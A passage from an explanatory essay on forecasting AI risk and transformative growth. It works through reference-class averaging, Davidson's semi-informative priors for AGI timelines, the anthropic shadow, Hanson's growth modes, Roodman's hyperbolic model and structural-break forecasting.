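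The species class, to which Freitas-Groff gives most weight, shows where the gap between the two averages comes from. He treats the share of species that died out as the chance that ours would. About half the species of large animals died out after humans arrived, which gives 50%. But he also allows for other intelligent animals, which as far as he knows have driven nothing to extinction. Dividing the 50% by the eight living species of great ape gives 6.25%, and dividing it by 450 species of primate gives 0.111%.

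The arithmetic mean of those three figures is 18.8%. For the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together and takes the root. With equal weights this gives

(1 × 0.0667 × 0.00111)^(1/3) ≈ 0.042

which is a probability of about 4.0%. The largest figure supplies almost all of the arithmetic mean, and the smallest hardly affects it. If the smallest were ten times smaller, the arithmetic mean would still be 18.8%, while the geometric mean would fall to 1.9%. Estimates that span several powers of ten therefore pull the two averages far apart. The full calculation also includes mammals that people introduced to islands. The estimated rise in a bird species' risk of extinction is 0.58 percentage points for each predator introduced and zero for each herbivore. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces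 zeros with the next-lowest value, and the result then depends on what that value happens to be.

The arithmetic mean is the better choice if the forecaster is unsure which case AI resembles. If each figure has a one-third chance of being the right one, the overall probability is their average, (50% + 6.25% + 0.111%) / 3, or 18.8%. The advice to use the geometric mean of odds is about pooling several people's forecasts of the same event, which is a different problem.

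The three figures also describe the same extinctions. They differ only in the assumed chance that AI will be like humans rather than like an ordinary ape or monkey, which is 1 for the first figure, 1 in 8 for the second and 1 in 450 for the third. Forecasters can therefore play reference class tennis within a single class by choosing different denominators. They would do better to state the chance they are assuming and argue for it.

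Freitas-Groff's averages across all the classes for extinction within fifty years are 3.75% and 0.0322%, more than a hundredfold apart. The estimates also depend on the outcome, as his means for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control are much higher, at about 16% to 26%.

He thinks the tennis objection is informative but not decisive. Some classes are more plausible than others, and a forecaster can at least see which ones produce the high and low estimates. In his data, people who think mainly about what humans did to other animals should worry more about AI. That is useful to know even for someone who rejects the comparison.

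### Working rules

A forecaster should write down the candidate classes before looking up how they turned out. Flyvbjerg's method, which *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) sets out in three steps, follows this order. The rule helps less when everyone already knows the results, as with mammoths and failed prophets. In that case, a forecaster can ask whether they would accept the same kind of class in a different argument. In the 2010 comments, one participant asked why Hanson would extrapolate a trend toward peaceful dealings for AI systems but not for aliens.

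Yudkowsky suggested listing the events as bare facts, without the labels that make them sound alike. Without its label, the 67% in the species row means that two thirds of the genera of large animals disappeared over some 36,000 years, during which humans reached new parts of the world. That is weaker evidence about the next fifty years than "species lost to a newly capable species" suggests. Farming is also weak evidence, since people planting crops and then multiplying faster has little obvious bearing on software that rewrites itself.

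Using several reference classes protects against choosing a bad one, provided the classes differ. Freitas-Groff sensibly gives less weight to classes that repeat each other, since three classes based on the same mammoths should not outweigh one based on asteroids. But nobody can list every class, and the ones that come to mind reflect the forecaster's experience. A reader of Manheim's essay concluded that forecasters should widen their uncertainty to account for classes they have not thought of.

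The forecaster should report the spread along with any average. Freitas-Groff's classes put the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. A reader who sees only an average such as 4% will not know that a reasonable change of method could move it by a factor of a hundred.

It also helps to say in advance what would make you drop a class. Someone using asteroids and supernovae might drop them after seeing evidence that AI systems pursue goals of their own, because a determined opponent is more likely than an accident to kill everyone. Someone using Hanson's transitions might drop them if one company kept a large lead for years, since in his account new methods spread.

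A condition of this kind also makes a claim of exception testable. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) argues that AI has made the old base rates for individual achievement obsolete, because people can fail as completely as before but can now achieve vastly more. A mathematician replied that AI tools sped up his own work by perhaps 1.25 times at best. If the two sides had agreed beforehand on how large a speed-up would count as leaving the class, say a doubling of finished work, they could have measured it then and again with each new generation of models.

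## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

World output has never grown by 30% in a year, and nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. A forecaster who divides occurrences by years gets a base rate of zero for both. A forecaster who took such zeros literally could never expect anything to happen for the first time.

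The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with the mirror image of this problem. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100% even after three mornings, which is far too confident. Laplace supposed instead that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance p of rising each day, and that before the first morning every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. A given p would produce N sunrises in a row with probability p^N, so after N mornings each value counts in proportion to p^N. The chance of one more sunrise is then

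∫ p^(N+1) dp ÷ ∫ p^N dp = (N + 1)/(N + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Three sunrises give 4/5. This is the rule of succession. It also covers an event that has failed to happen n times, whose chance on the next try is 1/(n + 2), small but never zero.

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) begins by applying the rule to AGI. He counts from 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, and treats each year as one trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. The chance of 16 more, up to the end of 2036, is

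65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. That leaves 16/81, or about 20%, for AGI by 2036.

Davidson thinks this figure is much too high. Anyone using the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% in the first ten, but ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length, and is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Like the rule, the common habit of expecting a thing to last about as long again as it has lasted so far ignores what we know about similar things. A building that has stood for a month will probably stand for much longer than another month, because most buildings do.

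### Four choices behind the number

Davidson keeps Laplace's assumption that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The most important is the first-trial probability f, the chance of success on the first attempt, which Laplace's rule sets at 1/2.

The number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast failures lower the estimate. The name comes from a way of reading Laplace's rule, in which the forecaster has seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the real record begins. After n failures, the chance on the next trial is

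1/(1/f + n/v)

If f is 1/100 and v is 1, a hundred failures lower the chance to 1/200. If v is 10, they lower it only to 1/110, which would suit a forecaster who has a firm idea of the difficulty from many close precedents. If v is 0.1, they lower it to 1/1,100, which Davidson finds far too large a change. He prefers values of v from 0.5 to 1 and mostly uses 1.

The start date marks the beginning of a regime, meaning that failures before it are weak evidence about the chance of success after it. Besides 1956, Davidson considers 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy a computer comparable to a human brain, and 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. Starting in 5000 BC cuts the forecast to 0.2%, but only if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research. When he weights each year by the technological progress made in it, the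 seven thousand years before 1956 count as 139 trials.

The last choice is what counts as a trial, which can be a year or an amount of research or computing. With v = 1, the product of the failure chances cancels as it did for Laplace, and for n failures so far and m trials ahead the chance of success is

m/(1/f + n + m − 1)

Laplace's f of 1/2 gives 16/(2 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/81 again. Davidson's preferred f of 1/300 gives 16/379, or about 4%.

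### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson estimates f from four reference classes. For each class, he estimates the chance of success it implies over several decades, then solves for f. If a class suggests a 25% chance of success within 100 years, then 100/(1/f + 99) = 0.25, so f is about 1/300. A 50% chance within 50 years makes f about 1/50.

| Reference class | Evidence | What it implies for f | Davidson's view of it |
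|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000. Cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most informative |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About 10 candidates, of which he expects less than half of one to arrive in a decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
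| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of resolution each year | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The second class is a check on the method. If the same reasoning, applied to every technology that scientists are pursuing, predicted several revolutions each decade, f must be too high. The first class lists only successes and leaves out the fields that failed, which the cautious estimate is meant to correct for.

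Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a best estimate of 1/300, and thinks a reasonable person could reach numbers at least three times higher or lower than those he drew from the classes. All four arguments also rest on research that people did. If AI systems speed up AI research before they reach AGI, the yearly chance will rise above any estimate based on these classes.

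### Counting researchers and computers instead of years

A year counts the same in this calculation whether a handful of people are working on AI, as in 1956, or more than 20,000, as in 2019. Davidson therefore tried trials based on the amount of research. He borrowed a standard model from economics in which technology A improves at the rate

A′ = δ · L · A^φ

where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how far earlier progress helps or hinders later progress. If φ is below 1, as the evidence suggests, integrating gives A proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is all the research done so far. If φ is 0.5, for example, doubling R quadruples A. Each 1% rise in R therefore produces the same percentage rise in A. Davidson assumes that equal percentage rises in A have equal chances of producing AGI, so a trial becomes a 1% increase in total research. He rejected the simpler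 idea of giving every researcher-year the same chance, because with an exponentially growing field a forecaster would be as hopeful after a thousand years of failure as before.

American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year and AI research by about 11%, so one year of AI research has about 2.5 years' worth of typical growth. The 64 past years therefore count as 159 and the 16 future years as 40. The chance by 2036 is 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or about 8%.

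The third definition counts each 1% increase in the computing power used in the largest training run, the computation that produces an AI model, as a trial. To convert between research and computing, Davidson used an OpenAI study, which had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, while total AI research roughly doubled. Since 44 is about 2^5.5, he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to five doublings of computing.

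The arithmetic is easiest in tenfold increases. Three hundred years of 4.3% growth make about 18 doublings of research, worth 91 doublings of computing, or 27.4 tenfold increases. That figure replaces 1/f. From a $1 computation in 1956 to the training of GPT-3 in 2020, which cost about $4.6 million, the price of computing fell by a factor of 10^11 and spending rose by a factor of 10^6.7, which makes 17.7 tenfold increases without AGI. Davidson expected the price to fall another hundredfold by 2036. His central assumption was that the largest run would by then cost $1 billion, which adds 2.3 more, for 4.3 in all. The result is

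4.3/(27.4 + 17.7 + 4.3) ≈ 9%

The −1 drops out because he divides computing into very small steps. Spending of only $100 million would give 7%, and $100 billion would give 12%.

He also tried anchoring the forecast to biology. One version starts at 10^21 operations, roughly what a human brain performs in two weeks, and ends at 10^41, an estimate of all the computation in the nervous systems of evolving animals. It spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 tenfold increases in between, so each gets 4%. This version gave 15% for spending of $100 million and 29% for $100 billion. Unlike the others, it makes the next step more likely after each failure, because ruling out one increase raises the probability of those that remain.

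To combine the versions, Davidson gave 30% of the weight to each definition of a trial and 10% to AGI being impossible, then shifted weight toward the versions under which 64 years of failure were least surprising. Suppose a forecaster starts with 20% on impossibility and the rest on the calendar version with f = 1/300. Under that version, the chance of failure up to 2020 was 299/363, or 82%, so the weight on impossibility rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82), or 23%. With f = 1/10 it would rise to 67%, because a forecaster who was very hopeful in 1956 has more reason to give up by now. The forecast for 2036 would then be 5.9%, lower than the 7.9% from f = 1/50.

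Davidson's overall estimate was 8%. He got his low estimate of 1% by setting f to 1/1,000 and ignoring computing, and his high estimate of 18% by combining an f of 1/100 with spending of $100 billion and mostly late start dates.

### The forecast at the end of 2026

If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar version will have 70 failures and ten years left. The chance by 2036 will then be 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379, or about 2.6%, down from 4.2% six years earlier. Each passing year lowers m by one and raises n by one, so the denominator stays the same and the whole fall comes from the shorter time remaining. The chance over a fixed 16-year window barely changes, from 16/379 at the end of 2020 to 16/385 at the end of 2026.

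The fall therefore reflects only the fact that AGI has not arrived. AI systems improved rapidly during those six years, but the calculation would give 2.6% even if they had not improved at all. Davidson designed it this way to give a starting point for someone who had been in isolation since 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether anyone had succeeded. In 2021 he thought his near-term figures were too high because they ignored how far the systems of the day were from AGI. Ruling out success before the end of 2025 cut his overall estimate from 8% to 4.6%.

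The 2.6% estimate for AGI by 2036 leaves out direct evidence about AI, which by 2026 pointed toward earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports this shift in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing. In one large survey of researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in a single year. The 2.6% is a starting point for a forecast, so it is not enough reason on its own to doubt AGI by 2036.

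Estimates based on the other definitions of a trial do change as the field grows. If research has kept growing at 11%, the researcher version now gives about 5%. The computing version depends on spending. Between 2012 and 2018, spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years. At that pace it would have risen from $4.6 million in 2020 to $1 billion by about 2025, eleven years earlier than Davidson's central assumption. Developers seldom publish the cost of a single run, and their total spending on chips and data centres also covers serving customers and smaller experiments.

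If the largest run costs $1 billion at the end of 2026 and the price of computing has fallen on Davidson's schedule, 20.8 tenfold increases in computation have passed without AGI. If spending on the largest run stays at $1 billion until 2036, falling prices alone add 1.25 trials, and the chance of AGI by then is 1.25/(27.4 + 20.8 + 1.25), or about 2.5%. If spending reaches $100 billion, the chance is about 6%. The version that spreads probability evenly up to 10^41 operations gives about 17% on the same spending.

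Reaching $1 billion early does not by itself raise the forecast, because the extra trials have failed. But it makes the old central assumption hard to defend, since keeping it would mean expecting no further growth in spending for ten years. The forecaster now has to decide how much further spending can rise, and that choice changes the forecast more than the passage of six years did.

### Objections to the method

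Some critics reject treating invention as a series of repeated trials, because early attempts usually have no chance of success. No attempt at AGI in 1956 could have worked, and lamp-makers in ancient Greece could not have produced an electric bulb however often they tried. Thomas Edison's filament tests were closer to repeated trials, each with some chance of success, but by then most of the time needed to invent the bulb had already passed.

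Davidson agrees that AGI was more likely in 1970 than in 1957. His main reply is that nobody has to believe the trials are real. With one virtual success, an f of 1/300 means a 50% chance of success within 299 years, which a forecaster can judge directly. Using months instead of years as trials makes f proportionally smaller but does not change the forecast. He also tried models in which AGI requires several independent achievements. If the chance of success in the first hundred years stays at 25%, requiring two achievements raises the calendar forecast from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%, because success becomes less likely in the early decades and more likely later.

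That reply works only for a forecaster who doesn't know how many achievements remain. Someone who knew that three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years, and applied Laplace's rule to each, would multiply three 20% chances and get 0.8%. Davidson's isolated observer has no such knowledge, but a real forecaster in 2026 has plenty of evidence about what AI systems can and cannot yet do, and that evidence could easily outweigh the starting point.

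A single probability also doesn't show how little the forecaster knows. A physicist who has measured an atom's chance of decaying at 1 in 300 a year and a forecaster who guesses 1 in 300 for AGI give the same number for next year. A century without the event would barely change the physicist's estimate but should lower the forecaster's to 1 in 400. Davidson's method captures this difference in v, but the 8% he reports does not show it. This can affect decisions, since a government weighing a precaution that is worthwhile only above 10% would reject it at 8%, even though several of the computing versions were above 10%. Davidson defended averaging the versions as right for someone who wants the best expected result, but accepted that other decision rules might need them kept separate. Reporting the 1% to 18% range beside the 8% partly answers the objection.

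The most damaging criticism is that f drives nearly everything. The table uses the calendar version with one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | Seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Epoch AI's guide to the method, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), identifies the reference classes and the upward adjustments for research and computing as the most important parts. It gives Davidson's f as 4%, but that is his forecast for 2036; his f is 1/300. Readers have to search for the judgments about reference classes and adjustments. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Hanson (2020) contrasted papers that state all their assumptions at the start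 with papers that scatter "key assumptions" through the text.

Davidson concedes that f is the most important input and one of the least certain. He answers that extreme values of f have consequences people may not want to accept. Someone whose forecast is around 1% cannot justify it by pointing to decades of failure, because those failures hardly change a low f. That person must have thought, before anyone started, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. He also denies that the method would make any wild event look likely. Turning lead into gold would get a much earlier start date, more weight on impossibility and very few current researchers, which lowers the estimate.

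These replies narrow the range but don't settle on a value. Forecasters may also count the failures twice. Anyone choosing f today knows that AI researchers have not succeeded, and may pick a low value for that reason before the formula lowers it again.

### When nobody would be left to count

The method treats each year without AGI as an observation, which is fair only if people would have been around to notice AGI's arrival. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that past frequencies understate the risk of disasters that tend to destroy their observers, an effect they called the anthropic shadow.

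Suppose a certain kind of disaster strikes in some era with probability P, and that when it strikes, observers survive to record it with probability Q. Among the worlds that still have observers, the share with such a disaster in their records is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the share is 0.05/0.55, or 9%. Observers who estimated the risk from their own history would underestimate it by a factor of more than five.

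For an event that leaves no observers, a forecaster who accepts this argument should drop the number of past failures, n, from the formula. Suppose, for illustration, that f is 1/100 and that a thousand years have passed safely. Leaving out those years raises the chance of disaster in the next ten years from 10/1,109, or 0.9%, to 10/109, or 9%.

Philosophers disagree about whether a thousand years of human survival is evidence that the yearly risk of extinction is low. Humanity would have had a 37% chance of surviving that long if the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000, and a 99.9% chance if it were 1 in a million. Someone who counts survival as evidence should therefore multiply the odds of the lower risk relative to the higher by 2.7. Someone who thinks it isn't evidence, because people could only ever observe that they had survived, should leave the odds unchanged. A forecaster can partly avoid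 the dispute by using records that would look the same whether or not humanity had survived. Craters on the Moon, for example, include those made by objects large enough to have ended human history had they struck the Earth.

Explosive growth does not raise this problem. If a country had grown by 30% a year for a decade in the nineteenth century, historians would know about it, so the absence of such episodes is ordinary evidence, though it comes from economies that ran on human labour. AGI is an intermediate case, because its absence is weaker evidence only to the extent that its arrival would have killed everyone. Even on the most pessimistic view the correction is small. With f = 1/300, dropping all 70 past failures raises the calendar forecast from 2.6% to 10/309, or 3.2%.

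## Counting past changes of regime

When an event would end a regime, a forecaster can use the endings of earlier regimes as the reference class and ask how often regimes end and how much changes when they do.

Hanson did this for economic growth a decade before the blog dispute about an intelligence explosion. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), he used 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Most came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred ancient output from ancient population, because nearly everyone then lived close to subsistence. Hanson fitted the estimates with a sum of four parts, each doubling at its own steady pace:

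output = a·2^(t/230,000) + b·2^(t/860) + c·2^(t/58) + d·2^(t/15)

Here t is time in years, and a, b, c and d set the starting size of each part. A small, fast-growing part can have little effect on the total for a long time and then come to dominate it. Hanson calls the period in which one part dominates a growth mode. For the time before people, he used the size of the largest animal brains as a stand-in for the economy.

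| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings it added | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | about 16 | |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.7 | about 150 times |
| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BC | 7.5 | about 270 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | more than 6.3 | about 57 times |

The table leaves out the 58-year part, which dominates from 1730 to 1903. Hanson found it hard to interpret and thought it was there mainly to smooth the change from farming to industry.

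If the next change speeds growth up by the same factor as one of these three did, the economy will go from doubling every 15 years to doubling every 3, 5 or 14 weeks. An economy that doubles every 14 weeks grows about 13-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3 weeks grows about 170,000-fold.

Hanson prefers even shorter estimates of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. They come from a second formula, (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which combines an old mode x with a new mode y. When a is 1, the formula simply adds the two modes, and when a is near zero, the new mode takes over very slowly. The best fit for the change from farming to industry was a = 0.094. On that reading, the industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, and growth looked slower in 2000 only because the change was still half finished. The new mode would overtake the old one in 2020.

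This prediction has not done well. With Hanson's fitted values, the formula predicts that world output would grow 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020). Hanson had found a similar weakness himself. When he fitted the formula to data up to 1900, it gave 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, while the simple sum gave 35-fold and actual growth was 37-fold. The range of 3 to 14 weeks is therefore easier to defend than the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. It becomes 4 to 18 weeks if the economy now doubles every 20 years, as it has recently.

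If the phase with a 58-year doubling time counts as its own mode, the change to industry becomes two smaller changes. The simple calculation then also allows a next doubling time of one year or four years. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19% a year, below the 30% that defines explosive growth. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an early announcement of the work, gave a range from one month to four years. The abstract of a later version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* gives a doubling time measured in days and says that the record only "weakly suggests" such a change within a century. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson applied speed-ups of 60 to 250 times to a 15-year doubling time and wrote that the economy might double in a week to a month, but those figures give three weeks to three months.

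### Years or doublings

The record of past changes also gives a rough probability, which depends on what the forecaster counts. Farming and industry both arrived in the past 10,000 years, and two changes in that time is a rate of 0.02% a year, or 0.2% a decade.

The forecaster could instead count doublings. The three completed modes ended after about 16, 9 and 7.5 doublings, so there were three endings in about 32 doublings, or 9% per doubling. An economy that doubles every 15 to 20 years completes half to two thirds of a doubling in a decade, so the chance of a change is 5% to 6% per decade. This is roughly 25 times the first estimate, though both use nearly the same history.

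| What the forecaster counts | Record | Chance in the next decade | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since the hunting mode began | 2 changes in 2 million years | 0.001% | 0.007% |
| Years since farming began | 2 changes in 10,000 years | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Doublings in the completed modes | 3 endings in 32 doublings | 5% to 6% | 29% to 37% |
| Doublings, including the present mode | 3 endings in 42 doublings | 3.5% to 5% | 23% to 30% |

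The last row is better than the one above it because it also counts the doublings of the industrial economy as evidence. By Hanson's count, that economy had doubled about ten times by 2008 without giving way to a faster one.

Counting years has the same fault as starting Davidson's AGI calculation in 5000 BC and weighting every year equally. The 10,000-year window is also arbitrary, because it opens with one of the two changes it counts. Doublings are a more sensible unit than years, but nobody has shown that each doubling is equally likely to bring a new mode. Hanson suggests that a new mode may require an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology, or that the number of chances to find one grows with the size of the economy. If the chance of a new mode were proportional to the economy's size, it would double each time the economy doubled, and the risk of a change would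 now be rising quickly.

Hanson's suggestion in 2008 that another change was overdue assumes instead that modes have a typical length. His preferred formula had given sample dates of 1976 and 1996 from the two previous economic modes, and both had passed. He added that if industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the change should come around 2075. That date is too early unless growth speeds up, because six more doublings from 2008, at 15 years each, would last until nearly 2100.

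Three cases are too few to distinguish between these possibilities. Even if we make the simplest assumption, that the chance of an ending is the same in every doubling, three endings in 42 doublings are consistent with a chance of about 2% to 15% per doubling. For an economy that doubles every 20 years, that is 1% to 7% per decade.

The method can be tested on only two past changes. A forecaster before farming, who knew only that the hunting mode had grown about 150 times as fast as the growth of brains before it, would have expected the next mode to double about every 1,600 years, but farming doubled every 860. A forecaster in 1700, with two speed-ups to go on, would have expected a doubling time of 3 to 6 years, but industry took 15. The first forecast was too slow by a factor of about two and the second too fast by a factor of three to five. These errors are fairly small for changes of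 this size, since extrapolating the previous growth rate would have been wrong by a factor of 57 or more. The forecaster in 1700 would have done worse on timing. Two endings in about 32 doublings imply a 6% chance of an ending per doubling. At 860 years per doubling, that gives a chance of less than 1% for the next hundred years, when the Industrial Revolution in fact began.

The early numbers are also uncertain. Hanson's hunting mode depends mostly on an estimate of 10,000 people two million years ago and about 4 million at the start of farming, which gives 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. If there had been 100,000 people at the start, there would have been only 5.3 doublings, or one about every 380,000 years. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson called the data on the early eras "pretty poor". He expected archaeologists to find that farming had deep roots and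 that growth had sped up gradually from about 100,000 years ago, and he cited evidence from stone tools and an early settlement in Jordan that seemed to agree. One would also expect gradual change in prehistory if there had never been separate modes.

### One long acceleration

On the rival account, growth has sped up throughout history because a larger economy grows faster. Roodman tested this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, using estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people living on $400 each, and ends at $73.6 trillion. Apart from random shocks, his model says that

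growth rate = s·Y^B

where Y is output and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, growth is hyperbolic, and solving the equation gives

Y = k/(T − t)^(1/B)

where k is a constant and output becomes infinite in year T. Roodman's best-fitting curve without shocks reaches infinity in 2047. It passes through $500 trillion ten years before that and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. Cutting the remaining time to a tenth multiplies output by about 61, so 1/B is about 1.8 and B is about 0.56. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by nearly half.

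History is not that smooth, so Roodman added randomness using mathematics that economists had developed for pricing options. In his model, a plague or an invention pushes output off its path, and the effects carry forward. He simulated 10,000 alternative histories from 10,000 BC, and in the median simulation output became infinite in 1527. When he started the simulations from 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The estimated chance that output never explodes was 1 in 10^69, which does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong. Davidson used the same model to estimate the first year of 30% growth and got a median of 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

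For each date, Roodman fitted the model to the earlier data, simulated paths to that date, and checked where actual output fell among them. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than even an accelerating trend would suggest, which is some evidence for a break. There are good reasons to think the model is wrong about the present. The four figures since 1990 were all low in the simulated range, and on the model's smooth curve the world economy would be growing by about 9% a year in 2026, about three times its usual rate.

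Davidson attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop that has since broken. Extra output used to mean more food and so more people, whose ideas raised output again. From about 1880, fertility fell in the richer countries as incomes rose, so extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. If he is right, Roodman's curve spans a structural break, and extending it is unjustified unless something restores the loop. Davidson thinks AI systems that could replace workers might do that, but this is an argument about causes, and the curve adds little to it.

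Roodman did not treat 2047, the year his model reached infinity, as a forecast, because he thought an infinity showed that a model had left the range in which it works. In a version with exhaustible natural resources, the take-off ended in a collapse. He concluded that the human economy is unstable and could spike or plunge.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, re-examined the early data and found very little support for the economist Michael Kremer's classic 1993 case that growth has been accelerating for thousands of years. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The archaeological and other series that Garfinkel trusted more were, if anything, slightly at odds with the theory. He accepted that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial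 Revolution, but thought a single transition explained this at least as well as a long-run trend.

An error in the population estimate for AD 1 could change whether we conclude that growth had sped up since prehistory. Suppose the estimates have population doubling between AD 1 and 1500, which is growth of 0.046% a year. If there were really 1.5 times as many people in AD 1 as estimated, population grew by only a third, or 0.019% a year.

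In a reply under Garfinkel's post, one commenter accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but did not think this favoured separate modes. Dropping them removes one piece of evidence for steady acceleration and one of the main pieces against it, since growth in that period was slower than steady acceleration would suggest. After 1500, when the data are better, growth rose gradually over several centuries. The commenter also objected that a theory of several modes has more adjustable parameters and so ought to fit better. Hanson's sum has eight, and Roodman's model has four. This is a fair criticism of Hanson's close fit, which had an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for the hyperbolic curve he tried.

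Garfinkel's criticism also applies to Hanson, who used many of the same population estimates. Neither reading of history is secure before about 1500. Holden Karnofsky, who had prompted Davidson's study, argued in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that the choice between them matters less than one might expect for whether explosive growth is possible. If history turned out to be a series of modes, he wrote, it would still suggest a good chance of explosive growth this century, though the argument would be somewhat weaker. He conceded that there is no strong reason to expect modes to follow a pattern. The two readings also draw on the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

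The choice between smooth acceleration and a series of growth modes matters more for what a forecaster should expect to see beforehand. If growth accelerates smoothly toward an explosion in the 2040s, it should already be far above 3%, so the slow decades since 1990 are strong evidence against that date. They are much weaker evidence against a new mode, which could begin with little warning. Hanson notes that each earlier change took less time than the old economy needed to double once, which would now mean less than 15 or 20 years. In one of his simulations, the growth rate rises noticeably in 2041, by 6% of its previous level, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

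Davidson also offers an "ignorance story" for people who trust none of these models. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Each time, anyone who had ruled out growth above the range seen so far would have been wrong. Davidson argues that without a good account of why growth rose before, it would be strange to rule out another rise. He would weight the steady trend of the past 150 years more heavily for near-term forecasts, because those data are recent and reliable, and the longer record more heavily for distant dates.

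The argument counters the claim that 30% growth is impossible, but it helps much less in estimating how likely such growth is. A person who predicted every decade since 5000 BC that growth would stay within its past range for the next ten years would have been right almost every time. The thresholds are also a poor guide to timing. Growth took about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and about 500 to rise from 0.3% to 3%, almost 13 times quicker. If the next tenfold rise had sped up by the same factor, growth would have reached 30% around 1940.

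### Letting the data say how breaks behave

Economists who forecast interest rates or inflation have far more breaks to learn from. They usually handle a break by discarding the data from before it, which leaves them with little data and no allowance for the next break. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) kept the data from old regimes and used it to learn about breaks.

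Pesaran and colleagues divide a series into regimes, each with its own average level, persistence and volatility. In every period the series either stays in its regime or moves to a new one, and they estimate the probability of a move from the lengths of past regimes. They assume that each regime's parameters are drawn from one common distribution. When past regimes were similar, this distribution is narrow and the old data help considerably in predicting what follows the next break. The more the regimes differed, the wider the distribution and the forecast become.

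The method produces a mixture forecast, which is a weighted average of the forecasts under every possible pattern of future breaks, such as none, one next month, one the month after, or two. It weights each forecast by the probability of its pattern. Where a pattern includes a break, the method draws new parameters from the common distribution. It also averages over the number of past breaks, which is uncertain.

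As a simplified example, suppose an interest rate has averaged 3% in the present regime, regimes in general have averaged 5%, and the chance of a break is 1% a month. The chance of at least one break is then 11% within a year and 45% within five years. Ignoring the time a rate takes to settle after a break, the forecast is 3.2% for a year ahead and 3.9% for five years ahead. A forecaster who ignores breaks would forecast 3% for both, with too narrow a range.

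In a 2006 paper in *The Review of Economic Studies*, Pesaran and colleagues tested the method on US Treasury bill rates, forecasting periods that they had not used to fit the model. The method beat others that ignored breaks, especially at long horizons, where a new break is more likely. One interest rate in one country is a limited test, but the series had broken several times within the sample.

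The method still assumes that the next break will resemble earlier ones, because it draws the new regime from a distribution fitted to the old regimes. That is reasonable for Treasury bills. The method could allow for another period of high interest rates, but not for an event such as the government ceasing to issue the bills.

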